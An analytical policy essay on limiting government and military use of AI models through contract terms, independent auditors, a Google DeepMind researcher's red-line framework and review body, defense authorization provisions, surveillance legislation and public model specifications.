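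The contract should have a separate clause on logs that states who keeps them, for how long, and that users cannot delete them. The developer does not have to hold the logs, because the customer can store them in a form that the customer cannot erase, as Italy did with Paragon's logs.

Fixed damages would work better for breaches of these supporting duties than for breaches of the limit itself. For example, an agency might owe $50,000 for each day it withheld the logs, and the developer would not have to prove how anyone had used the model. The charge would give the agency a reason not to delay, though it would probably be too small to deter a determined one.

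A right to suspend one use would let the developer enforce a limit without cutting off everyone who uses the model, as termination does. For example, the developer could block one office's bulk searches of location data while a neutral expert decided whether they were allowed, and the Army could keep using the model to translate its manuals. The contract would have to grant this right expressly, because GSA's terms otherwise forbid suspension during a dispute. To avoid endangering an operation, the parties could let a commander override the block by signing a statement that lives were at risk, which an auditor could check later.

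### What an independent auditor could find

An auditor with a security clearance could examine an agency's use of a model without passing any secrets to the developer. The auditor would tell the developer only whether the agency had complied, had not complied, or had kept too few records to tell. The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program ran short of outside assessors, but far fewer offices would need auditing under a use limit.

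A contract should include a right to audit and also require the system to mark sessions that open large datasets about people, because an auditor who reads sessions at random could easily miss rare violations. As an invented example, suppose an agency runs 100,000 sessions with a model in a year, and five of them break the limit. An auditor who reads 100 sessions at random has about a 0.5% chance of finding a violation. Now suppose the system marks 200 sessions, including all five violations. An auditor who reads 100 of those at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one.

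The government would still control the auditor's security clearance. An agency that disliked the auditor's findings could find a reason to withdraw that clearance, so the contract should name replacement auditors in advance.

### Turner's framework for Google

Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind scientist who publicly criticized Google's Pentagon deal, had drafted an alternative, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026). The framework combines two use limits with rules on where the models run and who checks them. It covers police and immigration agencies as well as the military, and applies to foreign governments too.

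Standard 1 requires "appropriate human control" over each decision to use force. An identifiable person has to form an independent judgment about each attack, which is stricter than Directive 3000.09. A system fails the standard if it proposes targets too fast for anyone to evaluate them, even if an officer approves every one. Turner exempted automatic defenses against incoming weapons and drones, so a base under attack by hundreds of drones could let a model choose which ones to shoot down. This exemption avoids one of the strongest objections to Anthropic's ban.

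Standard 2 forbids using AI to profile people from bulk data unless investigators have already identified them from specific facts. It covers data bought from brokers and treats any list of identified people as profiling. A judge must approve individual analysis of Americans anywhere and of everyone on US soil, regardless of immigration status. The Pentagon would object that this rules out searching bulk data for unknown foreign agents inside the country.

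The list of people at a protest would almost certainly violate Standard 2. But Turner left a possible loophole by exempting "overt, publicly acknowledged government data analysis for non-intelligence purposes". An office that announced it was studying crowds to protect a nearby base might claim this exemption.

Any use that might involve either standard would have to run on Google's cloud, or on hardware at the customer's site that stayed connected to Google. On isolated networks, Google would supply only models built for one task, such as translation, with their targeting and profiling abilities removed. The licenses would expire after 12 months. Turner concedes that a customer with the model's weights might restore the missing abilities, but he aims to make that more trouble than getting a general-purpose model elsewhere.

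Google would need the right to suspend a user within 72 hours of reasonably suspecting a violation. If a contract allowed "all lawful use", Google's reviewers with security clearances would need access to the government's legal memoranda, and an auditor acceptable to both sides would verify compliance. Prime contractors would have to apply the two standards to subcontractors at every level. The agency could not share the model with another agency without telling Google.

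### A review body that cannot block a deal

Turner also wanted to make it harder for Google to ignore its own limits. He expected its cloud division to "push deals through any loophole". Under his proposal, a seven-person body would review sensitive contracts, normally within ten working days, before Google signed them. Four members would come from AI research, two would come from the teams that work with government customers, and one would be an expert from another field, such as the law of war.

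The body could find that a contract violated a standard, but the chief scientist or chief executive could go ahead anyway after explaining why in writing. Each year, the body would tell Google's AI staff how many times they had done this. An employee could ask whether leaders had overruled the body on a project the employee worked on and, if so, refuse to continue working on it. The body could veto only changes to the monitoring and suspension tools.

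Employees have had some influence at Google, which did not seek more Project Maven work after thousands of them protested. But under this framework, employees would know little about disputes because the findings would be legally privileged. They might learn, for example, that leaders had overruled the body three times without learning what the three contracts allowed.

Turner also gave Google a financial reason to accept the framework. He cited a 2026 appeals court decision upholding a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI over torture at Abu Ghraib prison, and argued that a documented review process would help Google defend itself against a similar claim. He acknowledged that no court had held an AI supplier liable in this way.

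Google never adopted the framework. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) recounts sending the 25-page proposal to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues did a first review, but the senior staff never replied to Turner. Google signed its deal a few weeks later, and Turner left the company on June 9. Fortune reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's, so the Pentagon had little need to accept stricter ones.

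The review body would have reported to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. In August, Dean left to start a company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner had planned for such a departure by giving the chief scientist's powers over the body to its chair. Google could still have abolished the body, but only after giving its AI staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

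### If the agency refuses inspection

Suppose the Pentagon had accepted Turner's terms, and the office that listed the protesters refused to show an auditor its logs because the work was classified. Under the framework, that obstruction alone would require Google to suspend the service within 15 days unless the office restored access. Google would not have to prove that the list broke the contract. Paragon cited similar obstruction as its reason for ending its Italian contracts.

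Because both sides must agree on the auditor, the office could get around this rule without openly refusing, by rejecting one candidate after another. A contract could prevent this by naming several auditors in advance and treating a long delay as a refusal. Even then, the office would have had 15 days to use the list, and the Pentagon could respond to a suspension by invoking the Defense Production Act or designating the developer a supply chain risk.

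Under the framework, Google should also not sign a contract if secrecy rules would prevent monitoring. The Pentagon would probably not have given Google the access to classified work that monitoring requires, so the framework would most likely have stopped Google's classified deal and left the work to other suppliers.

### What the 2026 defense act requires

Congress can impose limits and inspections without the Pentagon's agreement. It often does so through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe several provisions of the act for fiscal year 2026 that concern military AI:

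| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Notify Congress when it waives the requirements of Directive 3000.09, and explain why | 30 days after each waiver |
| 1533 | Develop a standard assessment for AI models and apply it to major systems | June 2027 for the method, January 2028 for the assessments |
| 1535 | Report on its plans for advanced AI, including safeguards against misuse | January 31, 2027 |

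Section 1512 also required a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI systems, due by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026).

These provisions could help Congress notice a problem, though none of them forbids surveillance or autonomous weapons. The waiver notices are especially useful because they must be unclassified, but they can have a classified annex. The Pentagon does not have to send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected, and it needs no waiver for an autonomous weapon that passes the normal review.

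Section 1533 counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A surveillance system used only by an office of 40 analysts would not need the mandatory assessments. Basumallik and colleagues warn that small groups may use some of the most powerful systems for some of the most consequential work.

### The 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 went much further on weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon. The Pentagon would also have to record how each system selected its targets and track failures and near misses. The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

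The targeting records would help enforce a use limit because, unlike a developer's own logs, they might show whether an officer or a machine made the final decision to attack. But the draft would still allow lethal autonomous weapons, and it keeps the directive's vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

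Most of this language came from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced their own proposals. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would have banned AI from nuclear targeting as well. Liang notes that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

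The House version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act would mainly require the Pentagon to update its own policy within a year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's text was still the committee version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On October 22, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

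The U.S. House of Representatives' new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8 and refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The bill was not yet law on that date, so the Senate committee's rules were still proposals.

### How a surveillance law could tighten every contract

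A law against buying Americans' location data without a court order would address the protest list more directly. In April 2024 the House passed such a bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill covered law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so a Pentagon office could have argued that it was neither and therefore exempt.

A surveillance law would also affect contracts that developers have already signed. OpenAI, Google and the other suppliers allow any lawful use, so their contracts would no longer allow a use that Congress made illegal. No developer would have to renegotiate or risk a designation. Congress could also forbid the Pentagon from spending money on that use, which would expose officials who approved the spending to discipline or even prosecution.

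But secrecy makes laws hard to enforce too. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. People on a secret list of protesters would have the same difficulty. A law limiting surveillance would therefore need to require inspections and reports to Congress.

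### Inspectors general, Congress and whistleblowers

The Pentagon's inspector general could check compliance with a use limit without facing the retaliation a developer fears. The office already has broad access to the department's records, and Congress could order it to review a sample of sensitive AI uses every year. However, the defense secretary can stop some of its investigations on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. The president can also remove the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

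Reports to Congress may also reach very few people. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that the Pentagon can limit information about its most secret programs to a few leaders and staff of the defense and intelligence committees. It suggests ending this option for programs that develop weapons with the help of powerful AI. The paper is about reassuring foreign rivals, but Congress could apply the same change to surveillance programs.

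Whistleblowers would benefit if Congress turned a use limit into law. An analyst could then report the protest list as a violation of law, which existing channels cover, instead of as a breach of a company's contract. Under the procedure for intelligence employees, an inspector general has 14 days to assess an urgent complaint, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to Congress. But in 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine.

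Intelligence employees also generally cannot sue over retaliation. Congress could give them that right, or a reward like the one the False Claims Act offers whistleblowers. It could also let them report a suspected breach to a contract's cleared auditor.

### Whether contracts can do the work of laws

Tillipman argues that buying rules cannot replace public law on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it in private. Her example is OpenAI's revised surveillance terms, which followed a public backlash instead of a formal review. She also points out that the administration is removing standard procurement rules, which makes each negotiated deal matter more. She thinks Congress and the courts should answer questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

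Turner largely agrees that legislation is eventually necessary, but he does not want developers to wait for it. Under his framework, Google could retire a standard once Congress had passed a law at least as protective, with independent enforcement, if the chief scientist and five of the seven reviewers agreed. Congress's record supports his case for not waiting, since members of both parties sought the ban on AI nuclear launches in 2023, three years before it appeared in the Senate committee's draft.

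A contract can also address a danger that a law does not, such as a particular model's tendency to misidentify vehicles. If the developer runs the model, it can use a filter to block a forbidden request before any harm occurs.

Turner's reply works only if the Pentagon accepts the contract. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits and found other suppliers, while Google did not adopt even an advisory review. Developers also cannot easily coordinate. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms. A law limiting use would apply to every supplier and to models the government built itself.

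Congress could also strengthen contracts without writing every limit into law. For example, it could require an agency that accepts a use limit to keep logs and admit an auditor with a security clearance, and it could bar the agency from designating a supplier a security risk for asking about compliance. The government could still refuse the limit and buy from someone else.

### Public rules for the government's own models

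A government could also publish rules for the models it uses, whoever built them. Patell and Guest propose doing this through model specifications, documents that describe how an AI system should behave. A government could promise foreign rivals that its models will respect other countries' sovereignty, and promise its own citizens that the models will refuse to profile people from bulk data.

Another proposal is a public process for changing the specification, with monitoring and audits if the government removes a safeguard. Few people would have access to a version without that safeguard. Officials could still break the rules, but they would have to take steps that others might notice, and they would risk their reputations if the public found out.

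Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. Voters might care more about a promise not to spy on them, but they would have to learn that the government had broken it. A published specification does not prove that the model on a classified network follows it. People with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals, so an inspector would have to test the version in use.

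LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests giving Congress a role in selecting and designing the most important government AI systems. The Senate already confirms the heads of departments, and an AI system that did most of a department's work could matter as much as the person in charge. Congressional approval would protect a use limit only if it also covered later changes to the system. Otherwise an agency could win approval for a model that refuses to list protesters, then replace it with one that agrees to.
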